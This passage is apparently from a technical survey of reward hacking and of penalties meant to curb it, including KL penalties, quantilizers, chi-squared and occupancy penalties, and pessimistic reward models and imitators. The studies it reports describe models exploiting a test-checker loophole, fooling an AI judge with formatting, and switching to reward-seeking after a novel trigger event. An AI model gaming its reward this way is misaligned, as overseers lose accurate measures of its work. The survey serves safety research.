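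Adding noise of this kind is equivalent to *soft best-of-n*, which picks among the samples at random and gives higher-scoring ones more weight. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions, drawing 75 candidate actions each time. The method helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error. One weakness of soft best-of-n is that the weights depend on the size of the scores. If each extra point multiplies the weight by e, an action that scores 10 gets about 1,100 times the weight of one that scores 3. A quantilizer uses only the ranking, so its choice doesn't depend on how high the top score is.

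### Whether the gain is worth the cost

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* expresses doubt that quantilizing adds much to the base policy. Its author proposes building a quantilizer by best-of-n sampling, which means drawing 1/q samples from a language model that has learned to write as people do and returning the best one. A smaller q makes the system more capable by letting it do less ordinary things, but the danger also comes from those things. A smaller q also requires more computation. Drawing 1,024 samples takes 1,024 times the computation of drawing one and provides only ten bits of selection, since log₂ 1,024 = 10. The author suspects that the money would be better spent on a bigger model.

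*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if the true quality of the samples follows a normal distribution, even a perfect judge who always picks the best of N can expect at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. This limit is 3.0 for 100 samples and 4.3 for 10,000. The paper recommends pessimistic selection for imperfect judges.

One commenter replies to the objection that quantilizers are meant as an alternative to agents that search for the highest score with no expert to restrain them, not as a way to make an imitator safer. On this view, they suit tasks where the base policy is safe and mild filtering is enough. The commenter also suggests that training a second model on the filtered samples might avoid most of the extra computation. Carey's experiments did something similar by filtering the demonstrations once, before training.

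The guarantee holds even if a single action is arbitrarily harmful, as long as the expert takes it rarely enough to keep the average hidden cost at k. Another commenter's claim that the guarantee disappears if the hidden cost of an action is unbounded is therefore not quite right. The guarantee does disappear if hidden benefits are unbounded.

Whether extra capability must bring comparable danger depends on how rare the harmful actions are relative to the useful ones. In the park, accidents happen 1% of the time and the best safe route is only nine times as common, so a quantilizer can gain at most about 0.1 over imitation. Suppose instead that the collector knocked over the bin only once in 10,000 runs and took action 3 in the other runs that now end in an accident. Imitation would then have V = 1.50, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would have V = 2.96. The quantilizer would still have accidents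 ten times as often as the expert, but only once in 1,000 runs.

MIRI makes a similar argument about delegation. An agent that only has to reach some target could build a reward maximiser to reach it. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if the expert rarely would. If the expert's chance of launching a reckless maximiser is one in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000.

All of this depends on the base policy being safe, which *Quantilizers and Generative Models* treats as a serious problem in its own right. A prompt that asks a language model to write as a good and extremely capable person may produce text in the voice of someone who only believes they are good. With enough samples, it may produce text in the voice of a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant biologist. Such text would probably score well, and the quantilizer's bound would still hold, but k would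 be larger than assumed.

There is also no established way to train a quantilizer for tasks that need more than filtering. A researcher working on a related idea called this an open problem in a discussion published by Forethought, a research organisation. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes quantilizers more as a theoretical tool than as a design that could be built.

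## Penalising distance from the expert, and how high reward gets past the penalty

Quantilizers are hard to train for most tasks, but subtracting a penalty from the reward during ordinary reinforcement learning is easy. The penalty is usually proportional to the KL divergence between the agent's policy and the base policy, so the agent departs from the expert only where the extra reward exceeds the penalty. We assume for now that the agent knows the base policy's probabilities exactly, since not knowing them raises a separate problem.

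This penalty is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a reward model learns from people's comparisons and a language model is then trained to maximise the reward model's scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) says that the base policy is typically the language model after supervised fine-tuning, and that the penalty discourages the model from drifting away from this policy and exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

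### The best policy under the penalty

The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

E[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β is the price of one nat of divergence, in points of reward. The solution is

π\*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(U(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(a) · exp(U(a)/β) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange to get U(a) = β log(π\*(a)/π₀(a)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives, for any policy π,

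E[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is zero if π is π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the only optimal policy.

A very large β gives imitation, and a β close to zero gives pure reward maximisation. For values in between, raising an action's reward by β multiplies its odds relative to any other action by e, or about 2.7. The multiplier therefore grows exponentially with the reward and has no fixed ceiling, whereas the quantilizer's is capped at 1/q.

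### How a rare action becomes common

In the park, with β = 2.17, the factor exp(U/β) is 1.6 for action 1 and 100 for action 4, which knocks over the bin. Z is 3.07, so the agent takes action 4 about 33% of the time, compared with 1% for the expert. The agent's KL divergence from the expert is 0.92 nats.

The quantilizer with q = 0.4 has the same divergence, because it multiplies every probability it keeps by 2.5, and ln 2.5 = 0.92. But it takes action 4 only 2.5% of the time, and its true performance V is 1.175, compared with −11.9 for the penalised agent. The penalised policy has the highest explicit reward of any policy within 0.92 nats of the expert, and in this park it gets that reward by using most of the allowed divergence on the bin.

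| β | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of action 4 | Expected U | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (imitation) | 0 | 0.010 | 1.57 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.023 | 1.72 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.054 | 0.052 | 2.02 | −0.59 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.144 | 2.85 | −4.35 |
| 2.17 | 0.92 | 0.327 | 4.42 | −11.9 |
| 1 | 4.38 | 0.975 | 9.80 | −38.9 |

No value of β does better than imitation here. As β decreases from infinity, whether V rises or falls at first depends on the sign of the covariance between U and V under the base policy. In this park that covariance is negative, so V falls.

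The penalty is weak against rare actions because KL divergence depends only on the logarithm of how much more likely an action has become, weighted by how often the agent takes it. Suppose the expert takes some action once in a million runs and the agent takes it once in a hundred. That is a 10,000-fold increase, but the divergence is only about 0.08 nats. If the designers know only that the expert's average hidden loss is at most 0.5, this action could cause a loss of 500,000 each time, which would make the agent's average loss 5,000. A quantilizer with the same divergence would have an average loss of at most 0.54.

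A small divergence from the base policy does limit how much the average reward error can change, provided the errors are bounded. Wahi shows that if they all lie within a range of width M, the change is at most M√(KL/2). In the park, M is 50, so a divergence of 0.92 nats allows a change of up to 34 points, and the actual change is about 16. Because of the square root, reducing the divergence to a hundredth reduces the bound only to a tenth.

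Distance also doesn't indicate whether a policy has moved toward outputs the scorer overrates or away from them. In one of Wahi's examples, three outputs are equally likely under the base policy, and the scorer overrates one of them by a full point, so the average error is 0.33. A policy 0.28 nats from the base policy that shifts away from the overrated output has an average error of 0.15, while a policy only 0.013 nats away that shifts toward it has an average error of 0.4.

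### Scoring errors with heavy tails

The bound is no use if errors can be arbitrarily large. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the explicit reward as true performance plus an error X, so X is the hidden reward I with its sign reversed. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x. Financial returns are a well-known example.

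Suppose that, under the base policy, the probability of an action scoring above t is 1/t³ for large t. The agent picks a large t and raises the total probability of actions scoring above t to 10/t. Each of these actions scores more than t, so the expected reward rises by about 10 or more.

- With t = 1,000, the probability rises from one in a billion to 1%, and the divergence is 0.15 nats.
- With t = 100,000, it rises from 10⁻¹⁵ to 0.01%, and the divergence is 0.0024 nats.

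The agent can therefore achieve the same gain with less divergence by aiming for rarer, more extreme scores. If it also lets the gain grow slowly from 10 as t increases, its expected reward can grow without limit while the divergence goes to zero. With a light tail, such as a chance of e⁻ᵗ of exceeding t, each of the two steps would take about 10 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true performance is light-tailed, its average returns to the base policy's as the divergence approaches zero. The agent can then get arbitrarily high explicit reward with no gain in V. Z becomes infinite in the formula for the best policy, so whatever the value of β, any policy can be outscored by another.

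They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The name slightly overstates the result, since V ends up level with the base policy, not below it. In the park, V falls far below the base policy because the overrated action is also harmful. Quantilizing doesn't avoid the problem either. Under slightly stronger conditions, they prove that keeping only actions above a reward threshold also leaves V at the base policy's average as the threshold rises.

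The penalty works much better if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true performance, V. If V has no upper limit, its average then grows without limit as β goes to zero. This can fail if the errors depend on V. Suppose V follows a standard normal distribution, and the scorer makes errors only on answers within one standard deviation of the average. These errors have mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then come mostly from mediocre answers with large positive errors, and selecting for ever higher scores brings V back to the average.

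Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked approximately normal, though the result for random strings of tokens was less clear. They also searched for strings with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would be 13 nats from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 in reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, but they found no sign that heavy tails cause the reward hacking seen in language models. Errors that depend on quality are a more likely cause.

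Designers can rule out the heavy-tailed case by capping the reward. This makes sense if the extreme scores are mistakes. If they are real, as with a trading agent's profits, the cap teaches the agent to ignore large gains and losses.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of what happens as a policy moves away from its base, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, then optimised a language model to score highly on the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold reward rose at first and then fell.

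With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted to the data, the change in gold reward was close to

- d(a − b · d) for best-of-n sampling
- d(a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning

On these curves, best-of-n has lost all its gain when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning has lost all of its gain at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results from up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance.

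V follows a similar curve in the park with rarer accidents, where the collector knocks over the bin only once in 10,000 runs. It rises from 1.50 under imitation to 1.60 at β = 3, then falls to 1.49 at β = 2 and −9.4 at β = 1. Expected U rises throughout as β decreases.

In these experiments, adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. For a given divergence, the penalised and unpenalised policies had the same gold reward, although the penalised ones scored higher on the smaller reward model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so a divergence limit that suits one method may not suit another. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting any reward, and a small, well-aimed change can affect behaviour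 a lot.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for the over-optimisation curve in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separately trained reward model.

Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

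√(min(log M, K))

The formula comes from a model in which the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. A policy within K nats of the base can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the agent can do no better than the best of those, which is at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. The smaller of these two limits applies. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

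The KL limit should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises log M from 8.0 to 12.6, which supports a gain about a quarter larger. The model is optimistic in assuming that quality is normally distributed, which leaves out actions like knocking over the bin that are far worse than anything else the expert does.

### Rewards that track the goal only under the base policy

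Laidlaw and colleagues count an agent as reward hacking when U and V have a positive correlation r under the base policy, but maximising U reduces the agent's true performance. Without the first condition, maximising −V would count as reward hacking, even though −V was never a reasonable stand-in for V.

The park with rarer accidents meets both conditions. U and V correlate at 0.78 over the collector's runs, and an agent that maximises U gets −40, compared with her 1.50. The definition allows the two rewards to differ by any amount where the base policy rarely goes.

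It also leads to a guarantee. If we measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy, then

gain in V ≥ (1/r) · [ gain in U − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, which is the average of π(a)/π₀(a) over the agent's own actions, minus 1. For a quantilizer with q = 0.1, that ratio is 10 for every action it keeps in full and 10 on average, so χ² is 9. In the park with rarer accidents, the quantilizer's gain in U is 2.23 standard deviations and the square root in the formula is 1.89, so the formula guarantees that V is at least 1.84. The actual value is 2.96.

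Whenever the bracket is positive, V has improved. But designers need r, which depends on the true reward. If they estimate it from a few hundred of the collector's runs, they will probably see no accidents. U and V will then match perfectly, r will appear to be 1, and the formula will give a penalty of zero.

Chi-squared divergence rises much faster than KL divergence when a policy makes rare actions more likely. Raising the chance of an accident from one in 10,000 to 1% gives a KL divergence of 0.036 nats and a χ² of 0.98. Raising it to 10% gives a KL divergence of 0.60 nats and a χ² of 100. Penalising χ² also stops policies from exploiting heavy tails, provided the scores have a finite variance under the base policy, because no policy can raise the average score by more than √χ² times the standard deviation under the base policy. The step in the earlier example, which had a KL divergence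 of 0.15 nats, has a χ² of about 100,000.

### Comparing the states an agent visits

Laidlaw and colleagues also propose replacing the usual KL penalty, which compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state, with one that compares how often the policies visit each state, or each combination of state and action. They call this frequency the *occupancy measure*.

For example, suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps along a line, and the base policy goes left or right with equal probability. The base policy usually finishes within about 60 steps of where it started. An agent that goes right 60% of the time finishes about 200 steps to the right, though its divergence is only 0.02 nats per step. An agent that goes right 60% of the time on odd-numbered steps and left 60% of the time on even-numbered steps has the same divergence per step but stays near the start. A penalty on actions is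 the same for both agents, whereas a penalty on the states visited falls mainly on the first.

Something similar happened in their simulation of diabetes treatment, where the explicit reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. The learned policy usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy, but patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. They prove that nearly all penalties based only on action probabilities fail to guarantee a lower limit on the change in true performance. The two kinds of comparison are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, but they differ for agents that act over many steps.

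Visits are harder to compare than action probabilities, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' visits apart and estimate the divergence from its output. The table shows true reward in four simulations, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
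| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the worst results. But with the ordinary KL penalty, the pandemic and glucose policies were no real improvement on the base policy. The comparison uses each method's best penalty strength, which designers may not find if they can't measure true reward.

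### What the penalty costs in current training

A penalty strong enough to stop reward hacking can also stop useful learning. *ODIN* (2024) found this when a language model learned to earn reward by writing longer answers. A stronger KL penalty limited the length, but it also kept the model closer to its starting point and lowered its score against the original model. *ODIN* instead trained the reward model to score length separately, then discarded that part, which works for a fault the designers already know about.

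In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar drawback when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on programming problems whose checker had a loophole. The model could define its own test function, and the checker gave full reward if that function ran without an error. During training, every problem was preceded by the same system prompt, an instruction that cast the model as a programmer.

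| Training | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.0% | 0% |
| Reward alone | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% |
| KL penalty under the default prompt only | 44.2% | 0.2% |

When trained on the reward alone, the model used the loophole and gave a wrong solution in about half of its answers. A prompt that forbade cheating didn't help, as the rate under it was 53.6%. The ordinary KL penalty removed the hacking, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model under all four prompts tested.

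The formula for the best penalised policy helps explain why the ordinary penalty could work so well here. Under that policy, two answers with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the base policy. The loophole earns no more reward than a correct solution, so if the base policy solves a problem far more often than it cheats, the best penalised policy will also solve it far more often than it cheats. The bin is different because it earns more reward than any legitimate solution.

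Zhao and colleagues' own method, in the last row, lets the model change freely under the training prompt and penalises only changes in how it behaves with no system prompt. They suggest that this makes the model less likely to discover the loophole. When they instead trained a model on demonstrations of cheating, a similar penalty kept the cheating from spreading to other prompts but didn't remove it under the training prompt. The accuracy figures are less certain than the hacking rates. The 45.4% has a standard deviation of 6.3 points across runs, so it is unclear how much learning the ordinary penalty blocked.

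*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. The paper's experiments suggest why the choice depends on the reward. On school maths problems with a rule-based check, a model with 0.5 billion parameters reached 52.1% accuracy without the penalty and 44.2% with it. When a language model judged the answers instead, a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without the penalty and rose to 55.5% with it. The models trained without the penalty learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and formatting tags.

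### Changing the reward model or the training step

A *pessimistic reward model* gives low scores to answers that the data doesn't support, so that the agent can maximise the reward without a penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) starts with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly finds the highest-scoring answers out of 64 samples. It then trains the model to score those answers lower relative to answers from a reference policy, while still predicting the human comparisons. An answer can keep a high score only if lowering that score would contradict the comparisons.

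*Gradient regularisation*, which Ackermann and colleagues propose, does not change the reward model. It assumes that reward hacks are often narrow peaks, where a small change in the answer changes the score a lot. The method subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how quickly the expected reward changes as the policy's parameters change. This steers training towards flat regions, where Ackermann and colleagues found the reward model more accurate.

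The table compares both methods with the KL penalty. Maths results are accuracies, and the other results are percentages of answers that a judge preferred to reference answers.

| Task and reward | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, rule-based, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 (gradient) |
| Maths, rule-based, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 (gradient) |
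| Maths, model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 (gradient) |
| Maths, model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 (gradient) |
| Following instructions, 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 (gradient) |
| Summaries, 1B | 25.6 | 7.2 | 40.2 | 40.8 (pessimistic) |

Gradient regularisation did best in every row where Ackermann and colleagues tested it, including those with a rule-based reward. On summaries, the pessimistic model's lead over the KL penalty is too small to mean much. But the policy trained with the pessimistic model was 114 nats from the reference policy, compared with 9 for the one trained with the KL penalty, so a policy can move far from its base without getting worse. All these models are small, and we can't infer much from the results about an agent that can search much harder for flaws in its reward.

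Both methods also rest on assumptions that can fail. Xu and colleagues' guarantee requires that their reward model can represent the true reward exactly and that the data covers a good policy. In the park, if none of the comparisons include action 4, a pessimistic model can give it a low reward. But if the people making the comparisons see only how much litter each run collected, they will prefer action 4, and the model has to fit that preference.

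The theory behind gradient regularisation covers continuous actions, not text, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour a maximum that is flat but wrong. The park example has such a maximum. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number per action, and an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its number. Once the agent takes action 4 almost every time, small changes to these numbers hardly affect its expected reward. The gradient is then close to zero, so the method barely penalises a policy that knocks over the bin on every run.

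## When the agent is held to a learned copy of the expert

When the expert is human, the base policy in a KL penalty is usually a model trained on demonstrations. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell argue that using a model in place of the expert can remove most of the penalty's protection. Their main theorem is about an idealised learner that makes the best possible use of its data, so better training wouldn't solve the problem.

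### Close to the copy, far from the expert

A more careful litter collector takes her three ordinary routes with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and never knocks over the bin (action 4). Designers train a clone on 1,000 of her runs, adding one to the count for each action, as Tiapkin and colleagues do. The clone gives action 4 a probability of 1/1,004, or about 0.1%, even though none of the runs includes it.

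An agent that knocks over the bin one time in ten has a divergence of only 0.37 nats from this clone, but an infinite divergence from the collector, because she never knocks it over. If the agent maximises reward with a penalty of β = 1 per nat of divergence from the clone, it will knock over the bin 79% of the time. If the penalty were measured from the collector's own probabilities instead, the agent would never knock over the bin, however small the penalty.

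Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, so two villages that are each within a mile of a third are at most two miles apart. KL divergence does not obey it. The paper gives a two-line proof that the expert and the agent can both be as close as we like to the learned copy while the agent is infinitely far from the expert.

The problem arises because KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Cloning with log loss makes the divergence from the expert to the copy small, about 0.001 nats here. Log loss severely penalises a copy that misses something the expert does, but hardly penalises one that gives a little probability to something she never does. Safety requires a small divergence from the agent to the expert, which cloning doesn't control. Tiapkin and colleagues' guarantee also uses the divergence from the expert to the copy, which is enough when the reward is correct.

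If the clone gave zero probability to everything missing from the expert's demonstrations, its predictions would be certain even where the demonstrations provide no evidence.

### Description length

The main theorem shows that the room a very good imitator leaves for reward-seeking behaviour depends on how long a description that behaviour needs. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of something, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A very short program can produce a million zeros, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about as long as the record itself. The complexity of an event is the length of the shortest program that recognises it.

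*Solomonoff induction* treats every program that could have generated the data as a hypothesis and takes a weighted average of their predictions. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight, and programs that predict the data well gain weight. No computer can do this exactly, but the four researchers use it as a model of an extremely careful and open-minded imitator, one that never dismisses a hypothesis the data hasn't refuted.

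### The cost of switching to reward-seeking

Suppose that getting close to the maximum reward is dangerous, perhaps because it requires seizing control of the reward signal. The paper takes this assumption from earlier work without proving it. Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the first snowfall in the park.

1. Take any program that is a hypothesis about the expert, and build a twin. The twin behaves like the original until E happens. After that, it searches for a policy whose expected reward is above some target and follows that policy.
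2. The twin is longer than the original by at most D = K(E) + K(U) + K(target) + d bits. The first three terms are for recognising the event, computing the reward and stating the target. The constant d covers the code for the search.
3. The twin's starting weight is therefore at least 2⁻ᴰ times the original's. The two make identical predictions until E happens, so no earlier demonstration can change this ratio.
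4. Every hypothesis has such a twin, so when E happens the twins together hold at least 2⁻ᴰ of the total weight. For any sequence of later actions, the imitator's probability is at least 2⁻ᴰ times the reward-seeking policy's.
5. The divergence from the reward-seeking policy to the imitator is therefore at most D bits.

The published theorem divides D by log 2, but following the proof, it should multiply D by log 2 to convert bits into nats. With natural logarithms, the printed bound is still true but about twice as large as necessary.

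The agent adds D to its total divergence from the imitator only once, however long it goes on acting. If D were 60 bits, an agent could seek reward for a million steps with an average divergence of about 0.00004 nats per step. If the limit on total divergence is at least D, the agent can score above the target, so the best policy within that limit must do so too. Copying the imitator adds no divergence, so an agent that can wait may behave normally until something new happens and then switch to seeking reward.

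The size of D depends on the programming language, and the paper gives no figure. K(U) should be small for a reward that adds up numbers from a sensor. The target is harder to encode, because the program has to express it as a fraction of the probability the imitator gave to everything so far. If that probability is 2⁻ⁿ, a target within a factor of two of the maximum takes about log₂ n bits, plus a small overhead. This is roughly 20 bits when n is a million, and getting within 1% of the maximum takes about six more. A lifetime budget of a few bits might therefore prevent the switch, but it would also prevent nearly everything else the designers wanted from the reward.

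### Why more demonstrations hardly help

Training the copy on more data may reduce the room for this less than one would expect, because the number of demonstrations affects D only indirectly. With more data, more events have already happened, so the simplest new event takes longer to describe.

The four researchers prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the step number as the event. After a million steps, the next power of two is 2²⁰, which is new when it arrives and can be described by its exponent, 20. After a trillion steps, the next is 2⁴⁰, and writing 40 instead of 20 takes only a bit or two more. So a million times as much experience makes the simplest upcoming event only slightly more complex, and the agent never has to wait longer than it has already run. An agent that can wait longer can use step numbers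 with even shorter descriptions.

A longer history can also make the target harder to state, an effect the paper leaves out. By the estimate above, this adds up to about 20 bits for the same millionfold increase, and the safe budget would still grow by only a couple of dozen bits.

Real environments keep producing simple new events that could act as triggers, though a step number may seem an artificial one. The paper's example is developers of self-driving cars, who have enormous datasets and still encounter unprecedented road conditions all the time.

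### Total variation distance

Designers might instead use *total variation distance*, the amount of probability we have to move to turn one policy into the other. It is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, so an agent close to a good copy must also be close to the expert.

However, a limit on total variation allows the agent to do harm even when the copy is perfect. The four researchers prove that, under this limit, the agent raises the probability only of actions that maximise its reward. If it raised the probability of any other action, it could score higher by moving that extra probability to the best one, while staying within the limit. In the original park, where the collector knocks over the bin 1% of the time, a limit of 0.1 lets the agent move 0.1 of probability from the dullest route to action 4. It then knocks over the bin 11% of the time, and V falls from 1.07 to −3.03.

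A KL limit of 0.17 nats, which allows this policy, does about as badly in that park. But if the agent knows the careful collector's exact probabilities, any finite KL limit stops it from ever knocking over the bin, while a total variation limit of 0.1 still lets it do so one time in ten.

### A teacher that stops talking

The same paper includes an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the base policy. A small model scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, and that score was the agent's reward. Conversations lasted 256 tokens.

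The researchers first tried the usual per-token penalty, but couldn't find a good setting. The agent either ignored the penalty once it had found a strategy with a high reward, or never learned anything. They therefore built a fixed KL budget for each whole conversation into the agent's network, and raised the budget gradually during training. The final budget was 20 nats in three runs and 10 nats in four. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent had learned much less than the others.

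The agents learned to send empty messages as the teacher, because these tend to get empty replies, which the scorer treats as neutral and gives 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few messages. Once both sides had been silent a few times, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. The agents allowed 20 nats also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit in more replies and so earned more reward. A limit of 10 nats was too small for that switch, and the agents under it were only moderately successful at keeping the student silent.

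GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts, with margins of error of about two to five percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model v. 10-nat agent | 84.7% v. 15.3% | 71.0% v. 29.0% |
| Base model v. 20-nat agent | 88.7% v. 11.3% | 96.0% v. 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent v. 20-nat agent | 82.3% v. 17.7% | 85.7% v. 14.3% |

When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation but kept the budget the same, the divergence per token halved. Empty messages were still about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. They conclude that developers should look at the total divergence instead of the average per token.

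### Which steps the experiment tests

The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can push a predictive model into a simple pattern and be penalised for it only once. It doesn't test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple *because* they are near-optimal, as the researchers acknowledge. Silence was probably close to the best strategy here, but it is simple for unrelated reasons. The agent also didn't wait for an unprecedented event, and Mixtral is far from a Solomonoff imitator.

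It is also unclear whether the copy was at fault. A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the base policy does in only one of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, conversations. This would be true even if the base policy were the expert, since a KL penalty only weakly deters rare actions. The researchers argue that real teachers almost never answer a remark like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence, so the agent must be more than 10 nats from real conversations. This is plausible, but they could not measure it, and Mixtral's training text may include some broken transcripts. A cleaner test would use a program as the expert, so that its exact probabilities were available for comparison.

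The paper's statement that all leading language models are trained with a KL penalty is also out of date, since some developers now drop the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models on long chains of reasoning, drops it because such models have to move far from their starting point. The theorem doesn't apply to training without the penalty, where any protection has to come from the reward.

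### Taking the lowest plausible probability

The four researchers propose replacing the ordinary copy with a pessimistic one that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed for pure imitation in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). This imitator considers many models of the expert and keeps the plausible ones. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of those plausible models assigns to it.

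It ranks the models by their weight given the data to decide which are plausible. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. For example, if three models of the collector have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is 0.1, all three are plausible.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Weighted average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
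| 1 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.605 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.300 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.086 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.009 | 0 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.90, and with the remaining probability of 0.10 the imitator asks the expert to choose. If model B is right and the collector never knocks over the bin, an ordinary Bayesian copy still gives action 4 a probability of 0.9%, which an optimiser can multiply. The pessimistic copy gives it zero, so the optimiser can never take it.

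If the true model of the expert is among the plausible ones, closeness to the pessimistic copy implies closeness to the expert:

- For every action a, lowest(a) ≤ expert(a), so log(π(a)/lowest(a)) ≥ log(π(a)/expert(a)).
- Averaging over the agent's own actions gives KL(π ‖ lowest) ≥ KL(π ‖ expert).

The twins from the theorem can no longer help the agent, because taking the minimum across hypotheses means a strange hypothesis can only lower an action's probability, whereas in an average it would make strange actions more likely. At worst, the agent asks for help more often.

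The true model also has to stay in the plausible set as data comes in. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explain why it usually does. On average, 1 divided by the true model's weight never rises, so the chance that the weight ever falls to 1/100 of its starting value is at most 1%. If the true model starts with a weight of 1/1,000 and α is below 1/100,000, it has at least a 99% chance of staying in the set forever.

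Even a perfect repair only gives the agent the expert's exact probabilities. In the original park, an agent that knew those probabilities still knocked over the bin a third of the time at 0.92 nats. The pessimistic copy protects against things the expert never does, but much less against things she rarely does.

### How often the agent has to ask

An imitator that always asked would be safe but useless. Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on requests. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, A the number of actions and w the true model's starting weight, then the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

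A · (24/w + 12) / α³

Because this total is finite, requests must become rarer, but they need not stop. If θ were 1/√t at step t, its cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the agent would still make about 2,000 requests on average in the first million steps. With four actions, w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, the limit on the total is about 10²⁰. Cohen and colleagues call the limit's dependence on α and w a weakness and don't know whether it can be improved.

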